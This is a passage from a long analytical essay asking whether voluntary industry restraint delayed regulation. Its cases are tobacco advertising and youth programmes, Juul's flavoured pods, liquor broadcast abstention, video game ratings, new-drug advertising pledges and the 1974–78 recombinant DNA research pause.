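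Six radio companies, not the cigarette makers, sued to overturn the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, and they lost (*Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell*, Gasch, 1971). The cigarette makers sued over anti-smoking messages, which stations could still choose to air after the ban. The Tobacco Institute wanted the right to reply to these messages, but Judge Butzner and two colleagues refused.

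A less famous agreement from the same year is a much clearer example of voluntary restraint replacing a rule. In August 1970 the FTC proposed requiring manufacturers to disclose tar and nicotine levels in their advertisements, then suspended the proposal when they agreed to do so voluntarily. The public got the disclosure, and the FTC never had to defend its rule. The companies had a weaker obligation than the rule would have imposed, and disclosure suited their marketing because smokers were moving to low-tar brands. Doron reports that these brands' market share rose from under 1% in the late 1960s to about 16% in 1976. He suspects that the advertised tar and nicotine levels gave smokers a false sense of safety, and that people smoked more of the milder cigarettes to get the same nicotine.

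Cigarette makers in other countries also kept concessions in reserve. *Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, cites a 1969 memo in which manufacturers were willing to give up television advertising if pressure for a law became too great. The broadcast ban that followed in 1974 was far milder than the industry had expected. In Lebanon in 2000, industry representatives planned to list marketing practices they could concede, preferably voluntarily, and hoped to settle the matter "for many years to come", according to *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*.

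### Programmes for the young

In the 1980s the industry launched youth programmes to forestall legislation, using school materials, leaflets and later television campaigns. These programmes hardly reduced its sales. UCSF reports that researchers who studied nearly 500 internal documents about them found no sign that any programme discussed addiction or the other dangers of smoking. The programmes presented smoking as a choice for adults, and the Tobacco Institute hoped in one document that this theme "might prevent or delay further regulation". Landman and colleagues found that companies also used the programmes to oppose cigarette taxes and clean indoor air laws, so the industry was trying to delay far more than rules about children.

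Tobacco companies' televised smoking prevention advertisements had roughly no effect on smoking. Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs*, found that advertisements aimed at young people generally had no benefit. Among older students, greater exposure to advertisements aimed at parents was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days. They had survey answers from 103,172 students but estimated exposure from television ratings in 75 media markets, so they couldn't tell which students had seen the advertisements. Other differences between those markets could easily explain the 12% difference.

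In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) asked young people which smoking prevention campaigns they remembered and followed them over time. Those who recalled the industry's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign were more likely to say they intended to smoke soon, but no more likely to start. Those who recalled "truth", a rival campaign not run by the industry, were less likely to start. Relying on recall can bias the results, since teenagers already curious about smoking may notice such advertisements more.

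The two studies make it hard to defend the programmes as prevention, but neither supports the stronger charge that the programmes drove children to smoke. The director of Philip Morris's programme said in court that its aim was to delay smoking until age 18, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had marketed to the young and had not designed their prevention programmes to be effective (CNNMoney, 2006).

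It is hard to tell whether the programmes forestalled legislation, because most of their targets were state and local bills, and nobody has worked out how many of those would have passed otherwise. At the federal level, the programmes did not prevent the most ambitious rule the industry had yet faced.

### From the FDA's rule to the 2009 Act

In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes and issued a rule to protect children. According to FindLaw, the rule made selling to anyone under 18 a federal offence, banned free samples and most vending machines, and limited most advertising to black-and-white text. The industry sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the FDA this power.

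The majority relied partly on the tobacco laws that Congress had passed since 1965. It held that Congress had created a separate system of labels and advertising limits for cigarettes, and had excluded the FDA from it. The advertising code had helped the industry argue for the first of those laws, and Cullman's offer had eased the passage of the second. Restraint in the 1960s may therefore have contributed to a defeat for regulators more than thirty years later, but only through laws that industry lobbying had shaped much more than restraint had.

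Congress took another nine years to grant the FDA this power. Rabin found in 2008 that the industry's old political protection had largely gone by the turn of the century, but that attention had shifted to obesity and medicines. The FDA's commissioner told Congress in 2007 that he was uneasy about taking on tobacco regulation. When the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act passed in June 2009, Philip Morris supported it, while its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Denicolò's signalling model would predict this kind of split, because advertising limits do the least harm to the firm with the best-known brand.

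### Dividing up the 45 years

Voluntary restraint can explain a delay in regulation only if a rule was on the way, and for most of the period no federal agency was close to making one. In 1974, for example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down a petition to ban high-tar cigarettes because it decided it lacked the authority.

| Period | Stricter rule in prospect | What held it up | What restraint can explain |
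|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1972 | FTC warnings in advertisements | The 1965 law, then the terms of the 1970 Act | Part of up to 6½ years |
| 1969–1971 | FCC ban on broadcast advertising | Very little | None; the offer probably helped the ban |
| From 1970 | FTC rule on tar and nicotine disclosure | The voluntary agreement | Most of the delay, but disclosure went ahead |
| 1971–1996 | No general federal rule close to adoption | Doubt, lobbying, secrecy, agencies without authority | Little at federal level; unknown in the states |
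| 1996–2000 | FDA rule on sales and advertising | The industry's lawsuit | Little, and only through the earlier laws |
| 2000–2009 | A law giving the FDA authority | Congress | Little |

Some historians would give voluntary codes a larger role in delaying regulation. Corporations and Health Watch's *Voluntary Guidelines vs Public Oversight*, drawing on the historian Allan Brandt, says the industry claimed for decades that its guidelines made stronger rules unnecessary, and that this persuaded Congress not to act until the 1970s. But it also credits the industry's political contributions, which would probably have worked even if the industry had made a different argument.

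Doubt and secrecy seem to have mattered more than either. A congressman could defend voting against regulation in 1965 partly because the industry still disputed that cigarettes caused cancer. The companies also fought liability suits so stubbornly that they paid no damages to smokers for about four decades. This kept most of their internal papers out of public view. Rabin dates their reputation as a "rogue industry" to the mid-1990s, when those papers came out, and political support in Congress collapsed soon afterwards. In 1998 the companies signed a settlement with 46 states that restricted billboards, cartoon characters and other marketing. They accepted these limits to end lawsuits, and the limits were enforceable under the contract, so they were not voluntary restraint.

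Voluntary restraint probably delayed advertising warnings by a few years and kept tar disclosure informal. It explains at most a small part of the 45 years before the FDA gained its powers over tobacco.

### Juul's flavoured pods

The 2009 Act let the FDA extend its authority to other tobacco products, and in 2016 it did so for e-cigarettes. Manufacturers then needed the agency's authorisation to sell them, but the FDA let products already on the market stay while it worked out how to handle applications. In 2017 it postponed the deadline for those applications to 2022. Juul, a start-up whose small device heats nicotine liquid in disposable pods, took most of the American market during this period.

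The share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018, according to the federal government's annual survey. In September 2018 the FDA gave Juul and four other brands 60 days to explain how they would keep their products away from children, and said it might otherwise order flavoured products off the market. The threat was highly credible because the FDA could act without a new law or rule. The products lacked the required authorisation and were on sale only because the agency had chosen not to enforce the requirement.

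Juul withdrew its flavours in three steps:

1. In November 2018 it stopped supplying shops with mango, fruit, crème and cucumber pods. It went on selling them online with age checks, while mint, menthol and tobacco pods stayed in shops.
2. In October 2019 it stopped selling the same four flavours online.
3. In November 2019 it withdrew mint, leaving only tobacco and menthol.

Juul's first step was to withdraw mango and some other flavours from shops, but many customers switched to mint, which was just as easy to buy there. According to press reports, mint made up around 70% of Juul's American sales a year later. Past-month use of e-cigarettes among high-school students rose again, to 27.5% in the spring of 2019.

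Juul's rival Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, withdrew its own pod products in October 2018, citing youth use, and two months later bought 35% of Juul for $12.8 billion. The FTC sued in 2020, alleging that Altria had left the market as part of the deal, but an administrative law judge rejected the claim in 2022. Smaller rivals, with no such investment to protect, sold fruit-flavoured pods that fitted Juul's device or disposable e-cigarettes, of which Puff Bar became the best known. Because the market was so easy to enter, these firms could take the customers that Juul gave up through its restraint.

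In September 2019, during an outbreak of lung injuries that investigators later traced mainly to cannabis vapes, the Trump administration announced that it would take all e-cigarette flavours except tobacco off the market. The policy the FDA issued in January 2020 was much narrower, covering only pods and cartridges, not disposables, and exempting menthol. By then Juul was already selling only what the policy allowed. Juul's withdrawal of mint may have helped persuade officials to settle for the narrower policy, but vape shops and their customers had also campaigned against the wider ban in the run-up to an election, which is at least as good an explanation.

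The exemption for disposables mattered more than Juul's own actions. Among high-school students who used e-cigarettes, the share who usually used disposables rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Overall e-cigarette use among high-school students fell to 19.6%, but the minimum age for buying tobacco had just risen to 21 nationwide and publicity about lung injuries had frightened people, so no one can say how much of the fall was due to the loss of flavours.

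Restraint also gained Juul little time with the FDA. After health groups sued over the postponed application deadline, a federal court moved it up to 2020. Juul applied that July. In June 2022 the FDA refused authorisation and ordered all of Juul's products off the market, citing gaps and conflicts in the company's data on toxic effects, including data on chemicals that might leach from the pods. A court blocked the order the next day, and the FDA suspended it within two weeks. The agency withdrew the refusal in June 2024 and resumed its review. In July 2025 it authorised the Juul device with tobacco and menthol pods, though it can revoke the authorisation if, for example, use among young people rises sharply. The authorisation does not cover the flavours that Juul gave up in 2018 and 2019.

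## Liquor advertisements, video game ratings and new-drug advertising

American distillers kept their advertisements off the radio for sixty years, video game publishers set up a rating board in 1994, and drug companies promised in 2005 to wait before advertising new medicines to the public. In each case Congress considered a stricter rule and never passed it. Cusumano and colleagues count game ratings among the schemes that industries adopted to hold off regulation. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, could instead explain why Congress passed no law. If courts would have struck a law down, or lawmakers expected them to, the industry might have avoided it without restraining itself.

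The strength of this explanation depends on the date. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect advertising. It changed course in the mid-1970s, and since 1980 it has applied the *Central Hudson* test. Under that test, the government may restrict truthful advertising for a legal product only if it has a substantial interest, the restriction directly advances that interest, and the restriction does not go much further than necessary. The courts upheld the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising before this change, so the Congressional Research Service's *Prohibiting Television Advertising of Alcoholic Beverages* (2002) gives that precedent little weight.

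### Liquor stays off the air

After Prohibition ended in 1933, temperance campaigners began opposing liquor advertising on the radio. The FCC had no power to ban it, but according to History Matters' *The "Right" To Sell vs. "The Sanctuary of Christian Homes"*, the agency threatened offending stations with licence-renewal hearings, and broadcasters stopped taking the advertisements. In 1936 the distillers' trade body, whose members then represented 90% of the country's manufacturing distillers, promised not to advertise on radio, according to Broadcasting (1950). It extended the promise to television in 1948. Brewers and winemakers kept advertising.

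The threat of a law remained. In 1939 Senator Arthur Capper of Kansas was sponsoring yet another bill to keep alcohol advertising off the air, according to NAB Reports (1939), a broadcasters' bulletin. In January 1948 Heinl News Service's *Watered Radio Liquor Ad Ban Seen Even If Capper Defeated* (1948) called some kind of curb on liquor advertising "almost certain".

Congress came closest to restricting alcohol advertising in the early 1950s. *Dry Sentiment* (2025) traces how Protestant groups pressed the Senate into repeated hearings. In 1950 a Senate committee rejected a bill against alcohol advertising in all media by seven votes to six. In 1952 a narrower bill covering only liquor commercials on radio and television lost by the same margin. Television Digest (1952) reported that the bill's sponsor had predicted the full Senate would pass it.

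Harold Fellows, the broadcasters' chief spokesman, argued that the 1952 bill was unnecessary because the industry already policed itself. His argument had some merit, since hardly anyone was showing the commercials the bill would have banned. In terms of the pollution model, the voluntary cut already equalled the legal one, so a law could only have made it permanent. Permanence would have had some value, because the distillers went back on the air 44 years later.

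The committee margin was one vote, so the industry's abstention could easily have decided the result there, though the bill would still have needed to pass both chambers. The 1950 vote gives some reason to doubt that it did. The 1950 bill would also have banned beer commercials and magazine advertisements, which the abstention didn't cover, yet it fared the same as the narrower bill. However, the two votes are hard to compare because publishers had fought the wider bill and mostly ignored the narrower one.

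The distillers probably could not have kept this up for so long by themselves. Broadcasters had their own code, which banned liquor commercials. In 1958 only 60% of television stations formally subscribed to it, but Television Digest found that nearly all stations complied. Many did so reluctantly. At a broadcasters' conference in Boston that year, 65% of those surveyed approved of a station's plan to accept liquor advertising, but only 9% accepted any themselves.

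Broadcasting Telecasting's *Hard liquor advertising on radio-tv* (1961) explained that stations that refused liquor commercials feared provoking Congress into banning beer and wine commercials too. That year Publicker, a Philadelphia distiller outside the trade body, tried to free ride on its rivals' restraint by placing bourbon advertisements on an estimated 30 stations, only two of them television stations. Most of these stations were small. Larger stations, which Publicker's advertising agency presumed were subscribers to the broadcasters' code, approved of the commercials but said that using them might not be in their best interest.

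### Seagram's whisky commercial

Annual sales of spirits in the United States fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Regulation (1998), a magazine published by the free-market Cato Institute, describes a 1995 memorandum in which executives at Seagram, a leading distiller, planned to return quietly to broadcast advertising through cable and local stations. In June 1996 a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, showed a commercial for Seagram's Crown Royal whisky.

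Unlike Publicker, Seagram was a member of the trade body, and the other members soon followed its lead. On 7 November the eight members of the body's policy board, whose companies sold about 90% of the country's spirits, voted unanimously to replace the abstention with guidelines on the content and placement of advertisements. The trade body, now known as DISCUS, still describes the decision as a move to end "discrimination" against spirits.

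If the abstention had been holding back a law, that law would have been most likely to pass once the abstention ended. Politicians of both parties were angry. In *The President's Radio Address*, two days after the abstention ended, Clinton told the companies to "get back on the ban". The Republican leader in the Senate called the decision a big mistake. Representative Joseph Kennedy had already proposed one bill to ban liquor commercials from television and another to allow alcohol commercials before 10 p.m. to show only the product. Alaska, ten other states and Puerto Rico asked the FCC for a ban.

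None of this produced a rule. Kennedy soon conceded that a vote on an advertising ban was unlikely. In July 1997 the FCC split two to two on whether to open an inquiry. The two commissioners who voted no said the subject belonged to the FTC, according to RCFP's *FCC deadlocks on inquiry into liquor advertising on TV* (1997). An FTC official had already said it would be hard to treat liquor differently from beer.

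Most of the restraint survived anyway, because broadcasters continued it. The big networks and many cable channels refused liquor commercials, and in 1998 only about fifty local and cable stations were showing them. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, nearly three times what distillers spent on all advertising. The head of one cable company that accepted liquor commercials thought the networks also did not want to annoy the FCC's chairman while the agency was deciding whether to charge broadcasters for new digital channels.

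NBC tried again to run liquor commercials in December 2001, under 19 conditions that included a 9 p.m. start and a minimum age of 30 for actors. It gave up in March 2002 after criticism from lawmakers and others. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the distillers blamed pressure from brewers. After that, national television accepted liquor commercials only gradually. Crown Royal advertised during the Super Bowl in 2023. Congress has still not banned liquor commercials.

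### A rating board for video games

The video game industry had only weeks to respond to its first serious threat. On 9 December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent games, chiefly *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which players could tear out an opponent's heart, and *Night Trap*, in which the player watches hidden cameras to protect young women from attackers. Large toy shops stopped selling *Night Trap* within days, and its publisher, Sega, withdrew it in January 1994. Sega gave up little, because the game was more than a year old and revised versions soon appeared.

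Nintendo had already tried restraint on its own. It insisted on a version of *Mortal Kombat* without blood, while its main rival, Sega, allowed the blood if players entered a code. Sega's version sold better, and in 1994 Nintendo let the sequel keep its blood.

In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission that would oversee game ratings, but he made it clear that he would rather the industry did the job itself. The publishers formed a trade association that spring, presented their plan to Congress in July and opened the Entertainment Software Rating Board in September, and the bill went no further. The board sorted games by age, with "Mature" for players 17 and over.

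Video game ratings are the section's strongest case of restraint replacing a federal law. The threatened rule was specific, its sponsor had said what would satisfy him, and the industry supplied it within the year. The First Amendment is also a weaker explanation for the absence of a law here than it would be for a proposed ban, because requiring a label restricts speech less, and in 1994 the courts had not settled whether games were protected speech. But the bill required little of the industry, since it would have mandated information about games and, like the rating board, left the most violent ones on sale.

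The board avoided much of the free-riding problem because console makers and large shops refused unrated games. Enforcing the age limits was harder, since a shop that turned a teenager away lost a sale. In 2000 the FTC sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops without an adult, and 85% of them bought a Mature-rated game. The agency repeated the test for more than a decade. It also found that publishers routinely marketed such games to children under 17, and reported this to the Senate in its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2000).

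| FTC results published in | Children who managed to buy a Mature-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2011 | 13% |
| 2013 | 13% |

The board was already six years old at the time of the first of these tests, so ratings alone had kept few games from children. The share of children who could buy the games fell most steeply after 2003. Large retailers promised that December to check ages, while states and cities were passing laws against selling violent games to minors. Music shops, which faced fewer such laws, improved much less. They too had sold to 85% of the children in 2000, and in 2013 they still sold albums with a warning label to 47%. The tests covered only physical shops, not the growing trade in downloads.

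The ratings did not stop states from passing their own laws. California passed one in 2005 with fines of up to $1,000 for selling or renting a violent game to a minor, and judges blocked similar laws in at least six other states. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's law by seven votes to two. Five justices held that games have the same free-speech protection as books and films. California therefore had to show that the law was necessary to serve a compelling interest, a much stricter standard than the one for advertising.

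The majority cited the rating board and the FTC's figures in explaining why California lost. It reasoned that the voluntary system already did much to help parents, and that filling the "remaining modest gap" was not a compelling interest. Voluntary restraint had not kept the law from passing, but it helped the industry defeat it in court. The industry would probably have won anyway, since the majority also found the evidence that violent games harm children unpersuasive.

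Justice Breyer, who dissented, warned that shops might relax once the threat of a law was gone. The FTC's next test showed no sign of this, as the figure was still 13%. By then checking ages was routine, and parents might have complained if shops had stopped. The threat seems to have mattered more for starting the restraint than for keeping it going.

### Waiting to advertise new medicines

The United States is one of very few countries that let companies advertise prescription drugs directly to the public. Television campaigns became common after 1997, when the FDA made it easier to present a drug's risks in a short commercial. In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a heavily advertised painkiller, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand patients and can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. If a company advertises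 a drug as soon as it is approved, many people may therefore take it before doctors know how safe it is.

Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company, announced in June 2005 that it would wait 12 months after a drug reached the market before advertising it to consumers. This was a sacrifice, because companies usually began their biggest campaigns within a year of approval. Two weeks later the Republican leader of the Senate, Bill Frist, called on the whole industry to wait two years.

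In August the industry's trade body, PhRMA, published principles that asked companies to spend "an appropriate amount of time" educating doctors before advertising a new drug. Nearly all the large companies signed, but the principles did not specify a period. Pfizer chose six months. PhRMA had some excuse for being vague, since a fixed period agreed among competitors might have broken antitrust law.

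Proposals to restrict drug advertising continued after the pledges. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended restricting consumer advertising for a new drug's first two years. The following year a Senate committee approved a bill that would have let the FDA ban consumer advertising of individual new drugs for up to two years. Senators removed this power before passing the bill, and a House committee dropped a similar provision that would have allowed bans of up to three years.

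Opponents had argued that a moratorium would be unconstitutional, and a 2002 Supreme Court ruling gave them a precedent. The Court had struck down a ban on advertising compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix for individual patients, because the government had not first tried to protect patients without restricting speech. Drug companies, broadcasters and advertising agencies also lobbied hard against the moratorium. The pledges were already two years old when the committee approved the moratorium, so they had not satisfied its supporters.

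The law President Bush signed in September 2007 lets the FDA require companies to submit television commercials for review before showing them. The FDA can also fine companies for false or misleading commercials, up to $250,000 for a first violation and $500,000 for later ones within three years. PhRMA revised its principles in 2008 to encourage companies to consider setting their own fixed waiting periods.

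In 2026, waiting to advertise a new drug is still voluntary. In September 2025 President Trump ordered stricter enforcement of the rules on drug advertising, and the FDA said it would write a rule requiring television commercials to give fuller information about risks. That rule would cover only the content of commercials, so a company could comply and still advertise a drug on the day it went on sale.

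### Restraint or the First Amendment?

In *Alcohol industry self-regulation* (2017), Noel, Lazzarini and colleagues argue that alcohol advertising codes in the United States, Britain and Brazil were likely to delay regulation. Part of their American evidence comes from a 1985 hearing, where an Anheuser-Busch executive asked Congress to accept "vigorous industry self-regulation" in place of a ban or compulsory counter-advertising. His testimony is good evidence of what the brewer wanted but much weaker evidence that the offer influenced Congress, especially since opponents of regulation have also won with free-speech arguments, as Noel and colleagues acknowledge.

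Congress's response to a milder rule that courts would probably have accepted helps separate the two explanations. In 2002, the Congressional Research Service found it hard to predict whether a 24-hour ban on broadcast alcohol advertising would survive in court, but thought a ban from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. probably would. Congress passed neither. If the Constitution had been the only obstacle, supporters could have settled for the daytime ban. They seem to have lacked the votes, and the alcohol industry's political donations, most of them from beer wholesalers, probably hurt their chances. With new drugs, Congress gave up the moratorium but did pass fines for misleading commercials, which the First Amendment allows. This fits the idea that legal doubts mattered, though drug companies also found the fines much easier to accept.

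Broadcasting Telecasting (1956) reported that advertisers at a Senate hearing that year called a proposed ban on alcohol advertising a possible violation of the First Amendment. The Supreme Court's precedents were against them, so legal doubt explains little about the close votes of 1950 and 1952. Voluntary restraint is a more plausible explanation there than anywhere later in the liquor case. By November 1996, however, the distillers had ended their restraint, and the Supreme Court had just struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. No federal law followed, which may have been because of the courts or because too few members of Congress wanted one.

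The record is mixed in countries without a First Amendment. British distillers also ended a voluntary abstention from television in the mid-1990s, and Parliament didn't impose a ban, though it was free to. France and Ireland, however, have banned television advertising for spirits, and most countries forbid advertising prescription drugs to the public. Britain made the games industry's own age ratings legally binding on shops in 2012, a year after *Brown* had ruled out a similar law in the United States. These countries also differ from the United States in their politics and their attitudes to drink, medicine and business, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the Constitution.

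Voluntary restraint can also strengthen an industry's free-speech case against regulation. A court that asks whether a restriction is necessary will consider whether a voluntary scheme already achieves the same goal, as the majority did in *Brown*. Conversely, Noel and colleagues suggest that repeated violations of alcohol codes could help a new advertising law survive in court, because they would show that the voluntary alternative had failed.

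The most direct evidence would be private papers from the people who cast the deciding votes. For 1952, those people are the seven senators who rejected the liquor bill. The distillers' abstention deserves much of the credit if the senators cited it as their reason in letters and notes, but little if they mostly mentioned brewers, broadcasters or constituents. For 2007, the useful documents would be the legal advice that senators received about the moratorium and any drafts written to rescue it. A sponsor who gave way after being told that the courts would strike down the moratorium was responding to the First Amendment rather than to the drug companies' pledges.

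## The pause on recombinant DNA research, 1974 to 1978

Cigarette makers and drug companies restrained themselves when lawmakers were already threatening to regulate them. In July 1974, molecular biologists asked one another to stop certain experiments even though no legislature was considering a rule. The main bills came three years later, partly because of the scientists' own warning.

### A new way to join genes

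Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. This became practical in the early 1970s, when they learned to use restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it can join. A researcher can splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copy the frog gene along with their own.

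Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists feared that altered bacteria could infect a laboratory worker and spread, carrying antibiotic resistance, the ability to make a toxin, or genes from a tumour virus. They had no evidence that this would happen, but they couldn't rule it out. Many people entering the field were biochemists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they thought of microbes more as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' safety precautions.

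Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, first tried restraint on his own. In 1971 he was planning to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg put off the riskiest step after a colleague telephoned to object. But by 1974, according to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists elsewhere were requesting plasmids for the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

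### The letter

The National Academy of Sciences, at the request of a 1973 scientific conference, asked Berg to lead a committee on the hazards. On 26 July 1974 the journal *Science* published its letter. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have;
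- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

For experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) asked only for caution, so much recombinant work could continue. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to form a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

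The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method the year before, so some of the people best placed to run the experiments were promising not to. The pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's history. Nobody could have verified that, because the letter provided for no inspections or penalties, but at least one scientist, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, gave up work already under way. In a 16-page memorandum, he pledged to stop experiments of the first type and argued for stricter limits than the letter's.

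### From Asilomar to the guidelines

About 150 scientists, 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

The idea of biological containment did much to make a restart acceptable. Most earlier discussion had been about physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed for researchers to also use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. If a worker spilled or swallowed them, they would probably die.

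The participants were also thinking about the law. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and described how courts might hold them liable for accidents. One suggested that the secretary of labour might have the final word on their research. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to agree. The pause had begun as a safety measure, but by its last night some participants also wanted to forestall outside control.

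The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the full statement, but they included Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and matched each kind of experiment to one of them. The day after the meeting ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional text as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

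NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers. They graded the bacteria separately, and the middle level required a strain of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

| Period | Rules | What researchers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 to February 1975 | The letter | Defer two types of experiment |
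| February 1975 to June 1976 | The Asilomar statement | Contain most work; defer work with highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes and some cultures over 10 litres |
| June 1976 to December 1978 | The first NIH guidelines | Follow detailed containment levels; avoid some experiments altogether |
| From 1979 | Revised NIH guidelines | Use lower containment for most work, and none of the special rules for some |

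### The statute that seemed certain

Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted before Congress did. In the summer of 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tried to halt recombinant DNA work at Harvard. Harvard and MIT paused research at the P3 level at the city council's request while eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under an ordinance that Time described as only slightly stricter than NIH's guidelines. This was a simple case of interim restraint, which lasted a few months and ended with a binding rule. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that no federal, state or local proposal became law. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston area's regulations, argues that Cambridge also turned a question of national research policy into one of urban public health.

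Nationally, NIH could withdraw funding from institutions that broke its guidelines, but companies didn't depend on that funding. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director from 1975, chaired a committee of federal agencies that looked for an existing law to fill this gap. In *Summary Statement*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Fredrickson (1977) reported that no existing law or combination of laws would clearly cover all the work. The committee wanted a new statute under which the government would register projects and license laboratories, including those in industry.

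The threat of federal legislation was highly credible. That spring, Environmental Law Reporter (1977) found near-consensus that some federal law would pass, with only its scope and strictness in doubt. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license research facilities, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Representative Paul Rogers sponsored the main House bill.

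By the end of 1977 the bills were at risk of failing. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report for Congress, gives three reasons. First, NIH had broadened its advisory committee's expertise and duties. Second, scientists had come to think the risks were smaller than they had feared. Curtiss concluded from his experiments that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* posed no danger to people, infectious-disease experts meeting in June 1977 found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated, and another study showed that genes sometimes pass between simple and complex organisms in nature. Third, scientists lobbied hard and circulated favourable findings before publication. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that some of the people who had first raised the alarm were now fighting the strictest provisions.

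Some lobbyists wanted Congress to act. Universities feared differing local rules, which a mild federal law could override. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from Rogers's bill when an amendment weakened the federal standards, and that a congressman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. In March 1978 a House committee approved a bill that barred states and cities from setting their own standards. Two weeks later, according to *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research*, a House subcommittee backed a version that let states regulate when "necessary" to protect local health. Kennedy's bill had no strong federal override.

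On 1 June 1978 Kennedy and five other senators wrote to Joseph Califano, the health secretary, acknowledging that a law was unlikely to pass and urging him to use his existing powers. Califano's revised guidelines that December relaxed the containment rules but required a fifth of the members of each institution's safety committee to represent the public. He also added people with expertise in law, ethics and the environment to the national committee.

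### Companies outside the rules

About 30 industry representatives met Fredrickson in June 1976, three weeks before the first guidelines came out. They hesitated to promise compliance, mainly because they wanted to protect trade secrets. But from September 1979, NIH's committee reviewed companies' plans to grow recombinant bacteria in cultures above 10 litres. Firms including Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, and the drug company Eli Lilly submitted proposals voluntarily.

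The Office of Technology Assessment offers several explanations for the change. Companies still wanted to avoid a statute. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care, so a firm that ignored them risked liability. Compliance was also fairly cheap for drug makers, which already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. In the terms of the economic models, the guidelines easily achieved breadth of compliance because they required little depth.

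In May 1979 NIH's own advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to endorse in principle making the guidelines compulsory for institutions without NIH funding, but Califano kept them voluntary. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee was approving projects without any power over them. The committee also had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, but NIH rarely inspected their plants and couldn't punish them. The Office also worried that newer firms, which had not lived through the years when a law seemed inevitable, might take shortcuts.

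### How much time the pause bought

The experiments named in the letter were on hold for seven months until the Asilomar vote, and some for longer. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's committee, estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set research back two or three years at most. Some researchers lost more than others. Two European groups gained a head start of about a year while American rules prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus.

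Scientists used the first seven months to agree on precautions. They learned much less about whether the danger was real, because they could hardly measure the risks of experiments they weren't running. Fredrickson observes in the memoir that the Asilomar rules had the same drawback. Most of the reassuring evidence came after work resumed. Two British researchers had presented some at Asilomar, but the debate there moved too fast for people to absorb it.

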